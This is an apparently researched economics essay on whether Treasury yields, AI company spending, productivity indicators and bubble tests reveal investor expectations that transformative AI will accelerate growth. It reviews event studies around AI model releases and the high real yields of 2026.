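Few professionals can take such a risk for long. In the discussion under Chow and colleagues' post, one participant said that nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, uses the firm's money for interest rate bets that could last several years, and that anyone there who wanted to would have to leave and find backers with hundreds of millions of dollars. Another worried that belief in powerful AI might spread through a small, open-minded group of investors and then stall, leaving the last of them holding a position that nobody else wanted.

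### Whether investors think about it at all

A critic in the same discussion raised a more basic objection, that prices can only combine the thinking traders actually do. Traders study companies' products and sales in detail, but the critic argued that in early 2023 hardly any of them had estimated the probability of transformative AI, so bond prices could not reflect such estimates. Others answered that when traders ignore an important possibility, whoever considers it first can profit, and that Silicon Valley's ideas about AI were hardly secret.

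The two sides also disagreed about the Covid-19 pandemic. Some participants were stocking up on food in early February 2020, while US shares began to crash only on 20 February. But investors may have been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading abroad, since 21 February was the first day that at least three countries besides China each reported ten or more new cases. Even if investors were slow, they were late by weeks.

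Investor inattention is a weaker explanation in 2026. The large bond manager PIMCO has published an analysis of whether AI raises or lowers the neutral rate, the real short-term interest rate expected once temporary shocks have passed. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh has called AI the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes, according to The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*. Still, an investor can study productivity over the next five years closely without considering 30% growth or extinction.

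PIMCO also suggests that investors may have considered AI and concluded that it should lower rates. Households that fear losing their jobs may save more and want to keep those savings somewhere safe.

### When richer people still want to save

In the formula, growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra future dollar matter less to savers. New products could prevent that. If AI leads to a treatment in 2045 that adds ten healthy years to a person's life, people may want more money in 2045, however rich they expect to be. Nicholas Decker argued this in a January 2025 reply to Chow and his co-authors, and concluded that rates might even fall. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) featured his reply.

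Chow and his co-authors accept this exception and a second one. If people care only about how much they have compared with others, a boom that enriches everyone equally does not make anyone feel richer, and nobody saves less. The prospect of extinction would raise rates in either case. Both exceptions seem unlikely to hold completely, since most people would value some extra comfort for its own sake and would want some of it sooner.

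### A race to own AI

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, derives much higher rates from a different mechanism. In his model, AI takes over work that people used to do, and the income from that work goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of that income depends on its wealth when AI arrives, so households race to build up wealth beforehand. Maresca calls this a zero-sum contest because one household can increase its share only at the expense of others.

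If shares are proportional to wealth, the one-year real rate rises to between 10% and 16% before AI arrives, compared with about 3% without the race.

A rush to save would raise interest rates because savers would rather own capital than lend. Capital would give them a claim on AI income, and loans would not. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI arrives in the coming year, and that each dollar of capital a person then holds will bring a claim on AI income worth $2. Leaving risk aside, the claim adds 10 percentage points to the expected yearly return on capital. People would hold capital that earned only 2% in rent, but would want about 12% interest to lend their money instead.

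The result therefore depends on the assumption that owning capital gives a claim on income from AI and lending does not. If a Treasury bond counted as wealth in the same way as a share in a data center, savers would compete for both, which would push the bond's yield down.

### Workers who save because they expect to lose

A year later, Maresca reached almost the opposite result. In the abstract of his 2026 paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors get for holding shares instead of safe assets, rises from 6% to over 20%. Long-term bond yields fall only slightly at every maturity, even if AI spreads very quickly.

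In this model, the gains from AI go to people who own risky assets. Workers who live on their wages and cannot invest in those assets expect to become poorer, so they save as much as they can in safe assets. The formula still works if it uses the growth in these workers' consumption. If they expect to consume 1% less each year, an impatience of 1% and an aversion of 1 give a real rate of zero, however fast the whole economy grows.

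The safe interest rate is lower because the people whose saving sets it are assumed not to share in the gains. Chow and his co-authors had considered unequal gains in 2023 and thought they would matter less. They argued that investors influence asset prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the rich minority's wish to spend early would dominate. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

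The disagreement is about why the rich do not borrow from the workers. If the owners of AI shares could borrow freely at 0% to buy assets that return over 20%, they would keep borrowing until the rate rose. Safe rates can stay near zero only if such borrowing is too risky for the owners or if nobody will lend them enough. That is possible if AI shares might also collapse, but a gap of 20 points is a large profit opportunity for investors to pass up.

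Maresca does not think that either paper refutes the other. The Breakdown quotes him as writing that they "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

### A boom first, cheap money later

The rich can also lower interest rates by saving more. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which AI does workers' tasks and the income from it goes to the owners of capital. The owners value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Suppose they discount the future at 4% and the real interest rate is 3% at their current wealth. If their wealth triples, the rate in his model falls to 2%.

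The model's lower rate therefore depends on the assumption that the people who gain most from AI would rather keep their money than spend it. Without that preference, the long-run rate in the model would equal impatience, however rich the owners became. Research on household saving suggests that the rich spend a smaller share of their income, so the assumption is reasonable, though the strength of the preference is hard to estimate.

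Andrews and Farboodi cite the model as a reason why good news about AI might increase the demand for safe assets and lower Treasury yields. The model itself doesn't go that far, because it has a single interest rate and no separate market for safe bonds. In the version revised in July 2026, the real rate also rises during the boom, because optimistic investors overvalue AI capital, companies rush to build it, and owners put off spending to pay for it. The rate settles below where it started only after the economy has built enough AI capital.

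Other models also link good news to higher investment and higher rates, because companies that expect better returns want to borrow more. But the economist Raj Chetty showed in 2007 that companies may instead delay irreversible projects until they know more, which would lower rates. Companies have not waited in the current boom, so the first effect is probably stronger for now. In Caballero's model, if investors lose confidence before the economy has built enough AI capital, the economy returns to its original state and does not reach the lower long-run rate.

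## What bond yields have done

Yields on US government bonds tended to fall around the main AI releases of 2022 to 2025. But by November 2026, the government was paying a higher real yield than at any ten-year auction since 2002. In theory, good news about AI can move real rates in either direction.

### Yields around thirty AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi ran the main event study, a test that compares price changes around chosen news dates with changes at other times. The July 2026 version covers major releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They chose these four companies because their models ranked near the top of a public leaderboard more often than anyone else's. Because two releases fell on the same day, the study has 30 dates, 16 of them in 2025.

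The study followed yields on ordinary Treasury bonds with maturities of 1 to 30 years and inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) with maturities of 2 to 20 years. On average, yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities around AI model releases and were still lower six weeks later. A ten-basis-point fall raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about 3%.

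Yields move every day for many reasons, so a fall of that size could be chance. To check, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per calendar year as the real list, and measured how yields moved around them. The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect. For the ten-year Treasury yield, it was below 0.01 with a window of 15 trading days on either side of each release, and 0.04 with 30 days on either side.

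Random dates don't account for the possibility that a laboratory may rush out a model because a rival has just released one. A second test therefore kept the real release dates and shifted the whole record of yields forward or back by up to 199 trading days. This requires many months of yield data after each release, so the test covers only releases up to early July 2025.

Releases can impress or disappoint people. Andrews and Farboodi sorted them by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, for the date when the first general AI system will appear. To count as general, a single system must pass a demanding conversation test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

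The table gives p-values corrected for the number of maturities and bond types tested, because with so many tests a few would look significant by chance. Economists usually want a value below 0.05.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days each side | Random dates, 30 days each side | Shifted yields, 15 days each side | Shifted yields, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
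| 17 where forecasts moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 where forecasts moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Bond yields fell mainly around the encouraging releases, and the evidence is good only for the shorter windows. Three months of trading include a lot of news unrelated to AI. The 2025 releases were also so close together that the longer windows cover every trading day of that year, leaving no ordinary days for comparison.

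Andrews and Farboodi also ranked all 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, because a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. Over the shorter windows, releases that brought the forecast forward tended to come with larger falls in yields (corrected p-value 0.003). Over the longer windows, the corrected p-value was 0.441, which is no evidence of a link.

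The result doesn't depend on any one release date, including that of GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. A bank failure can lower yields on its own. Leaving out certain pairs or trios of releases makes the falls statistically insignificant, though yields still fell on average. The falls in long-term yields were also unusually large compared with those around random dates drawn only from days with other important events, such as Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences or Treasury auctions.

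Oddly, though, yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the typical release. Some outsiders do get early access, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But a few testers are unlikely to have moved the Treasury market two or three weeks ahead. Laboratories may just have happened to release models when yields were already falling.

### What investors would have had to believe

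In the simplest model, where everyone shares in the economy's gains, falling real yields mean investors expect slower growth, are less certain about growth, or see a smaller chance of extinction or limitless abundance. Andrews and Farboodi tried to separate these explanations using TIPS yields, assuming that AI would start to affect long-run growth after ten years.

Greater uncertainty would have lowered yields more at longer maturities, but the study found almost no such tilt. Apart from that, yields fell by 0.098 percentage points per release. If risk aversion is 2, this corresponds to a fall in expected growth of half as much, or 0.049 points a year. It could also mean that the yearly chance of extinction or abundance fell by 0.098 points. Over all 30 releases, the fall would total 1.47 points of expected annual growth or 2.93 points of yearly probability.

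Neither total is believable. If investors expected 2% growth in late 2022, they would have ended up expecting about 0.5%. For the yearly chance of extinction or abundance to fall by 2.93 points, it must have started at 2.93% or higher, which amounts to at least a 59% chance within 30 years.

A change in the chance of extinction or abundance can't fully explain the change in bond yields, because it would leave the ratio of Treasury prices to TIPS prices unchanged. That ratio rose for long-dated bonds, probably because investors came to expect less inflation.

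Andrews and Farboodi find the simple model's assumptions implausible and turn to other explanations, such as Maresca's and Caballero's models. They also consider whether AI news makes US government debt look safer, but the price of insuring it against default hardly changed around the releases. That counts against this explanation, at least for outright default.

Shares didn't respond systematically either. Nvidia's share price and the S&P 500 moved around both encouraging and disappointing releases roughly as they did around random dates. This is weak evidence about beliefs, because a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the discount rate would raise the price of a share trading at 25 times profits by only about 2.5%, and share prices often move by more than that in a week.

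Around the 17 encouraging releases, TIPS yields fell most on short-dated bonds. News about growth in the late 2030s should mostly affect longer-dated bonds, so perhaps investors were expecting the Federal Reserve to set lower interest rates over the next few years.

Another puzzle is that yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases. On a different Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the disappointing releases and 1.3 around the encouraging ones, so the disappointing releases may have been mildly good news. However, most of those increases date from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast had passed 95% by the autumn of 2023.

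### Open and closed models

The flagship models in Andrews and Farboodi's list are all closed, meaning outsiders can't download them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight releases from companies such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open models up to August 2025.

Fifteen trading days after a closed release, 30-year Treasury yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower than before it, relative to their trend. After an open release, they were 11 to 15 basis points higher. Across all releases, the change was close to zero. TIPS yields also fell after closed releases, by 7 to 10 basis points, and rose after open ones, by 7 to 9.

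The gap between the two kinds of release is the best-supported part of this result, since chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The evidence for a rise after open releases is weaker, and in several of Björkegren's tests the rise was hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in yields. Björkegren found no consistent effect of a model's quality, its distance from the best model at the time, or whether an open model was Chinese, so these differences do not explain the gap.

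Björkegren also found no consistent effect of whether Metaculus forecasts had moved earlier or later, the distinction that mattered most to Andrews and Farboodi. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, their own result weakened but kept the same direction.

Yields haven't moved in the same direction after strong models from DeepSeek as after those from OpenAI, which suggests they aren't responding to AI progress in general. Perhaps this is because investors care about who will profit. A better closed model enriches a few companies and their owners, who may save much of the gain, while a better open model lets many companies build their own AI systems, and they may have to borrow to do so. Björkegren mentions both possibilities, but also that the release dates may line up with market movements for some unrelated reason.

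Including open models also makes the implausible totals less of a problem. If AI releases as a whole barely changed yields, there is no need to explain why investors would have lowered their growth expectations by 1.47 points.

### The neutral rate since 2020

The neutral rate, the real short-term rate expected in normal times, should rise if people expect a lasting increase in growth. Most estimates for the US have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tried to find out which news raised the rate.

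Four daily estimates based on bond prices track the average real short-term rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead, after removing the extra return they want for holding long-term bonds. Three of the estimates also use different data or adjust for how hard TIPS can be to sell. The four estimates rose by 96 to 147 basis points from their low points in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

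Christensen and Rudebusch then added up the changes in three-day windows around particular kinds of news. Their AI list has 26 releases, almost all from Andrews and Farboodi's list, though it dates Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seven weeks earlier. They also chose 52 dates with news about the federal budget, such as cost estimates for new laws and surprise votes.

| Days counted | Average change in the four neutral-rate estimates, in basis points | Range |
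|---|---|---|
| All days | +116 | +96 to +147 |
| Around budget news | +23 | +17 to +34 |
| Around AI releases | −28 | −35 to −23 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −23 | −39 to −6 |

AI releases therefore pushed the estimates down, if they had any effect. Because the windows are short, this is useful support for Andrews and Farboodi. Christensen and Rudebusch criticize their windows of 31 and 61 trading days for letting in too much unrelated news. But the statistical evidence is modest. Three of the four estimates are significant at the 10% level, and only one of those is significant at the 5% level.

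The ten-year TIPS yield fell by an average of 1.29 basis points a day on the 75 days in the AI windows around releases, or about 97 basis points in total. A lower neutral rate accounts for only about 28 of those basis points. The rest must have come from lower expected rates over the next few years or a smaller reward for holding long-term bonds.

Yields also fell around Federal Reserve meetings, so the results since 2020 don't support Christensen and Rudebusch's idea that investors might wait for the Federal Reserve before revising their views on AI or the budget. They had considered this because the three days around each meeting accounted for most of the long decline in US yields before 2020. Ignoring overlaps between the windows, about 144 basis points of the average rise came on days with none of these events, and they call the rise a puzzle. Since neutral rates seem to have risen in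 many countries, they suggest looking for global causes, such as weaker trade and financial links between countries.

### The record yields of 2026

The yield on 30-year Treasuries passed 5.3% in August 2026, its highest since 2007. It reached 5.664% on 5 October (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%*, 2026). On 3 December the 30-year yield was 5.403% and the ten-year yield was 5.056% (More, *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%*, 2026). The ten-year yield slipped to about 5.02% on 4 December, after news that the US had unexpectedly lost 6,000 jobs in November (*US-Staatsanleihen*, 2026, on the German finance site Aktiencheck).

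Real yields rose as well. In September, Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) showed that most of the increase in the ten-year Treasury yield since late February had come from its real part. Between 27 February and 23 November, the ten-year real yield rose from 1.72% to 2.78%, and the 30-year real yield rose from 2.43% to 3.19%. The February figures come from *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026) and *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026), and the November figures come from Aktiencheck's *US-Anleihen* (2026), which takes them from Trading Economics.

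| Yield | Start of 2026 | 27 February | 23–24 November | 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year real | 1.94% | 1.72% | 2.78% | about 2.9% |
| 30-year real | 2.63% | 2.43% | 3.19% | about 3.3% |
| 30-year nominal | 4.83% | 4.63% | 5.29% | 5.40% |

The real yields for 3 December are estimates, which assume that expected inflation had not changed since late November.

These real yields are high by the standards of the past twenty years, but not of longer periods. The ten-year real yield reached 4.41% in January 2000, when investors were excited about the internet, and the economy then grew at ordinary rates. So a real yield near 3% doesn't necessarily mean that investors expect extraordinary growth.

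### Inflation, the Federal Reserve and government debt

Expected inflation doesn't seem to explain the rise in yields, even though consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure. When the Treasury sold ten-year TIPS on 19 November, they yielded 2.15 percentage points less than ordinary Treasuries, according to Aktiencheck's *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). This gap, known as breakeven inflation, is the average inflation rate at which both bonds pay the same. It was the lowest at a ten-year TIPS auction since January 2021.

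Investors seem to expect inflation to fall, so it would add little to long-term yields. David Enna, who writes about TIPS, thought 2.15% was highly unlikely as an inflation forecast and blamed that week's market turmoil for the low figure. If worried investors were selling TIPS in a hurry, the real yield was temporarily too high and the breakeven rate too low.

Inflation can still raise real yields through the Federal Reserve. Its policy rate was between 3.75% and 4%, and traders put the chance of a quarter-point increase on 9 December at about 95%. They expected roughly four increases by September 2027, according to another Aktiencheck article, *US-Anleihen* (2026). In the four trading days to 13 November, the ten-year real yield rose from 2.66% to 2.91% while breakeven inflation stayed near 2.2%, probably because investors had decided that interest rates would go higher.

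But an expected change in policy has much less effect on a 30-year bond. Suppose that since February investors had raised their forecast of the real policy rate by two points for each of the next three years. The average forecast rate would rise by 0.6 points over ten years and by only 0.2 over thirty. Yields actually rose by 1.06 and 0.76 points by late November, so policy could explain more than half of the rise at ten years but only about a quarter of it at thirty.

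The 30-year yield is roughly an average of the ten-year yield and the rate for the following twenty years. By this calculation, the real rate for years 11 to 30 rose from about 2.8% in February to 3.4% in November. The Federal Reserve has little control over rates that far ahead, so something else must have raised them.

Government debt is a good candidate to explain the rise in long-term yields. In Christensen and Rudebusch's budget windows, the ten-year Treasury yield rose a total of about 65 basis points between 2020 and September 2025, while the official forecast of federal debt ten years ahead rose by about 20% of GDP, or about three basis points for each percentage point of GDP. The neutral rate rose much less in the same windows, so most of the effect was probably the extra return that lenders want for holding a growing supply of long-term bonds. The total is too imprecise to rule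 out chance, and the study ends before the increase of 2026. Even so, debt fits a rise in distant rates better than tighter policy does.

The economy was also growing quickly, with GDP rising at a rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Aktiencheck's *US-Staatsanleihen* (30 November 2026). Strong current growth gives the Federal Reserve a reason to raise rates, and may also have made some investors more hopeful about growth in later years.

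### Borrowing by the hyperscalers

Cloud companies that sell bonds to pay for data centers compete with the government for lenders' money. Aktiencheck's *US-Staatsanleihen* (3 December 2026) cites an estimate by the rating agency Fitch that non-financial US companies with good credit ratings sold about $940 billion of bonds in the first ten months of 2026, up 33% from a year earlier.

Spending has grown even faster than borrowing. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from company reports and forecasts. The total was $155 billion in 2022, $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, with about $755 billion forecast for 2026. The 2026 figure is 2.4% of US GDP, well above the roughly 1.5% that telecommunications investment reached in the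 late 1990s, though some of the money goes to other countries.

The borrowing explanation fits 2026, when yields and spending rose together, but it fits earlier years badly. The neutral rate rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, when these companies' spending was flat. In 2025 their spending increased by 69%, but the ten-year real yield fell by about 0.3 percentage points and the 30-year real yield rose by only about 0.1.

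The extra borrowing also looks too small. Fitch's figures imply that companies issued about $230 billion more in bonds than in the same months of 2025, or 0.7% of GDP. If corporate bonds affect yields as much as government debt does in Christensen and Rudebusch's data, that would add about two basis points to the ten-year yield. An older estimate, by the economist Thomas Laubach, is that long-term real rates rise by about 25 basis points when the expected federal deficit rises by 1% of GDP. By his estimate, the extra borrowing would add 18 basis points if lenders expected companies to keep borrowing an extra 0.7% of GDP every year.

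These calculations could be too high or too low. Fitch's total covers many companies that have little to do with AI, and some of the bonds replace old ones, so new borrowing by hyperscalers is smaller. But investors may be expecting much more borrowing. If companies borrowed all of the nearly $5 trillion that UBS thinks they could invest by the end of 2028, about 16% of GDP, the smaller estimate would imply a rise in yields of roughly 50 basis points. The true effect should be lower, because companies will pay for part of the investment out of profits.

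AI spending may raise yields more than the bonds companies issue to fund it. Building data centers takes workers, electricity and equipment, whether a company borrows or uses its own cash. AI investment accounted for about a fifth of US growth in the year to the last quarter of 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter. If that extra demand keeps inflation up, the Federal Reserve will set higher rates, and AI will have raised real yields even if investors don't expect growth to speed up permanently.

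### What the spending implies about growth

Companies would not spend this much unless they expected to earn it back, so Wachter and Wachter use the spending to estimate how much growth companies expect. In their model, a company adds data centers until the last one just covers its cost. If AI equipment becomes twice as productive, the company eventually wants twice as much of it. The planned increase in spending up to 2027 then implies that productivity in the AI sector has risen by a factor of about 2.7.

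That increase alone would add about 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, to match the wide range of industry forecasts. Their most extreme scenario adds 58 points to GDP by 2030, although their introduction puts the figure nearer 40. They infer from share prices that the chance of a jump in each year after 2030 is about 4%.

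Together, these imply expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk. Investors who believed this would expect AI to speed up growth, yet the real safe interest rate in the model rises by only about half a percentage point. In the simple saving formula with an aversion of 1, moving from 2% growth to a certain 7% would raise the rate by five points. In the model, uncertainty increases demand for safe bonds enough to cancel nearly all of that rise. The extra return on shares rises by about three points instead.

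This is the strongest argument that the yields of 2026 are compatible with investors expecting growth to speed up, because an increase of half a point fits easily within the rise since February. But no company had published a forecast for 2027, so the total of $1.09 trillion is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate. The 50% chance is an assumption, and the result for long-run growth depends on it. The model also assumes that the spending will pay off on average. Companies that fear being left behind might build too much, or build to take customers from each other, and then the same spending would be much weaker evidence about growth.

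Economists who start from the tasks AI can do get much smaller estimates. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years. That estimate is old by the standards of AI progress, but the gap between it and 7% a year suggests how much the results depend on the method.

### Why yields fell around releases and rose overall

Event studies can show yields falling around AI releases even while the overall level of yields rises. Christensen and Rudebusch's AI windows cover 75 of the 1,431 trading days from January 2020 to September 2025. The ten-year TIPS yield fell by about one percentage point in total on those 75 days and rose by about 2.6 points on the other 1,356. AI releases may have pulled yields down a little while inflation, debt and other news pushed them up by more.

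The studies also cover different years. The releases in Björkegren's study end in August 2025, Christensen and Rudebusch's data in September, and the releases in Andrews and Farboodi's study in December. The rise that took yields to their 2026 records began at the end of February, so none of these studies can show whether AI news contributed to it.

Investors learn what AI can do from model releases, and how much companies will spend on data centers from quarterly results. Andrews and Farboodi chose releases because they have less to do with company finances. Good news about a model might lower yields, for instance because workers save more, while news of another $100 billion of data centers raises them. In that case, adding up yield changes on release days alone would miss the main way AI has raised interest rates.

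The falls in yields around model releases are therefore good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but poor evidence that they expect it to slow growth. They do count against the simple view that each better model raises real rates by making everyone expect to be richer.

The level of the 30-year real yield also supports only a limited conclusion. At the end of 2022, it was 1.2 percentage points below the rate that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's model gave without transformative AI, and they saw such low yields as evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI. The yield is now 3.19%, about 0.4 points above the model's rate, so that evidence has gone. A 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add slightly more than 0.4 points. But the model was so far off in 2022 that it is only a rough guide, and tighter monetary policy and more government debt could account for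 all of the change since then.

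## How to tell expected acceleration from other causes

The high real yields of late 2026 fit a belief in faster growth, but they also fit heavy government borrowing. Every other signal has at least two possible causes as well, so the pattern across all of them is more useful than any one reading. Anyone can check the pattern in four steps:

1. Write down what each explanation predicts.
2. Check whether prices and statistics have really left their usual paths.
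3. Group the signals that share a cause.
4. Decide in advance which readings would count for or against expected acceleration.

### What each explanation predicts

The table compares five explanations.

| Signal | Expected acceleration | Profitable AI, ordinary growth | Temporary chip shortage | Speculative bubble | Lower interest rates or more appetite for risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rents now | Little change at first | Up | Up sharply | Up while investors pay for data centers | Little change |
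| Rents agreed for later years | Up | Up | Little change | Up, then down | Little change |
| Chip shares relative to software shares | Probably up | Up | Up a little | Up fast, then down | Little change |
| Pay for leading AI researchers | Up, with long commitments | Up | Little change | Up, mostly in shares | Little change |
| Pay for scarce workers outside AI | Up | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
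| Tax on share pay | Up | Up | Up a little | Up, then down | Up |
| Corporate and sales taxes | Little change at first | Mixed | Corporate tax up later | Little change | Little change |
| Long-term real interest rates | Probably up | Little change | Little change | Little change | Down, if lower rates are the cause |
| Best way to recognize it | Real rates and pay rise outside AI too | AI prices rise, real rates do not | Rents fall when new chips arrive | Prices outrun any plausible profits | All long-dated assets move together |

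A chip shortage is the easiest cause to recognize, because it raises current prices but hardly moves prices agreed for later years. Expected acceleration is much harder to separate from a belief that a few AI companies will become very profitable. Both raise chip prices, AI shares and researchers' pay, so the difference should appear outside AI, above all in long-term real interest rates, which expected faster growth would normally raise. But flat real rates would not rule out expected acceleration, because in Maresca's 2026 model fast growth comes with low rates when workers expect to lose out.

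A bubble can coexist with any of the other explanations. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* defines a bubble as the part of a price that expected future payments can't justify. Investors may pay that part because they hope to resell for more, while also expecting AI to speed up growth. Evidence of a bubble would therefore mean that share prices overstate this expectation, but investors could still hold it.

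### Nordhaus's six tests

Economic statistics can't reveal what investors expect, but they can show whether an acceleration has begun. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that growth was about to speed up without limit. He wanted to know how easily capital can replace labor, and whether five quantities were rising:

- productivity growth;
- capital's share of income;
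- the stock of capital relative to output;
- information technology's share of that stock;
- productivity growth that official accounts miss.

*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on an online forum, gives results for a slightly different list of six. Productivity and wage growth were slowing. Capital was shrinking relative to output, and capital goods other than computers were getting cheaper only slowly. Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and information technology's share of capital was also rising. At those rates, each share would take a century or more to become dominant.

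Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, as in the 2015 version of the paper. The result describes the economy before ChatGPT and extends past trends in a straight line, although an acceleration would make them curve. One reply on the forum objected that the method relies on limited, fairly short-term data and on strong assumptions about how technology changes the economy.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests for its tracker: productivity growth, capital's share and information technology's share. It dropped the other three:

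- How easily capital replaces labor, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret.
- Capital relative to output, because the direction is unclear. Companies may install a lot of machines before output grows, which raises the ratio, but the ratio would later fall if each machine produced more and more.
- Productivity growth missing from official accounts, because nobody publishes regular figures. The lab hopes to add this with a measure of its own.

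### How the Stanford tracker rates a series

The tracker has 12 indicators, and the lab rates each one in the same way:

1. It arranges the indicator so that a rise points toward transformation.
2. It fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for the tendency of one unusual period to follow another.
3. It simulates many artificial histories from that trend and refits the trend to each, because the original estimate could be wrong.
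4. It simulates what would have happened after 2019 if the indicator had stayed around its fitted 2010 level.
5. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulated values.

An average at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence. Any other average is neutral.

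Because the simulations hold the trend flat after 2010, an indicator can get a strong rating by continuing its earlier trend, even if nothing new has happened. Suppose an indicator stood at 30 in 2010 and has kept rising by 0.2 a year, as it did before, so that it reaches 33.2 in 2026. If the simulated values typically differ from 30 by 1.5, that is around the 98th percentile and counts as strong evidence. The lab chose the flat trend deliberately, because it regards a persistent trend as evidence too.

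These were the ratings in the July 2026 update.

| Indicator | Rating | Recent behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Continues a long rise |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Continues a long rise |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not clearly outside its historical range |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
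| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above average |
| Output growth | Neutral | Near average |
| Growth in output relative to labor and capital together | Neutral | No break |
| Growth in output per hour | Neutral | No break |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
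| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral | Flat, below an earlier peak |
| Growth in energy use | Neutral | Near average |

The two measures of capital's share of spending include payments to capital at every stage of the supply chain. If the share reached 100%, machines would make more machines without any workers.

If the 12 indicators were unrelated and nothing had changed since 2010, two or three would reach "mild" or better by chance. Six did, and none was contradictory. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because several indicators overlap and some were already rising before 2019. Only the real interest rate depends directly on what investors expect. Its rating will respond slowly to the rise in yields since February because the lab uses a one-year average.

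### A test for explosive prices

A bubble must keep growing to last. If investors require a return of 8% a year and see a 10% yearly chance of a collapse, the bubble must grow by 20% a year while it lasts, since 1.08/0.9 is 1.2. Suppose a share's future profits are worth 100, a value that grows by 3% a year, and its price also includes a bubble of 10. The price rises by 4.5% in the first year and by 7.8% in the tenth. Economists call a price explosive when its growth keeps speeding up in this way.

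Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published a widely used test for such prices in 2015, known as PSY. It estimates a simple equation, usually with prices in logarithms:

price this month = constant + δ × price last month + noise

The price wanders at random if δ is one, while each rise tends to bring a bigger one if δ is greater than one. The researcher estimates δ for every stretch of data above a minimum length. For each stretch, she subtracts one from the estimate and divides by its standard error, then keeps the largest result across all stretches. She runs the same search on thousands of simulated random price series to see how large that result can be by chance.

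Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, applied the PSY bubble test to prices from January 2017 to January 2025. From December 2022 onward, they found bubbles in the Nasdaq and in all of the "Magnificent Seven", the largest US technology companies, except Apple.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, ran the PSY test on monthly Nasdaq prices from 1975 to 2025 and found no explosive episode after 2020. They found one from November 1999 to March 2000, at the peak of the dot-com boom, but the evidence was only moderately strong. The largest test statistic was 2.199, which is significant at the 10% level (critical value 1.996) but not at the 5% level (2.239).

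The minimum length of the stretches tested may explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues had 611 months of data and used stretches of at least 50 months, so any rise since late 2022 was mixed with earlier years. With eight years of monthly data, the same rule would allow stretches as short as 19 months.

Their main finding is a more serious problem for the test. They simulated share prices with no bubble, in which a new technology temporarily raised dividend growth. PSY wrongly signaled a bubble in 93% of the simulations when applied to share prices and in all of them when applied to prices relative to dividends, compared with the 5% expected of a sound test.

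The reason is in the arithmetic of present value. In their model, the technology adds this amount to the logarithm of the share price:

T = g₁ + ρg₂ + ρ²g₃ + …

Here g₁ is the extra dividend growth next year, g₂ the extra growth the year after, and so on, while ρ is about 0.97. Until the extra growth starts, g₁ is zero. Each year brings all the later terms one step closer, so T grows by a factor of 1/ρ, or about 3% a year. A bubble in the same model grows at the same rate, so a price chart alone isn't enough to tell a bubble from expected growth.

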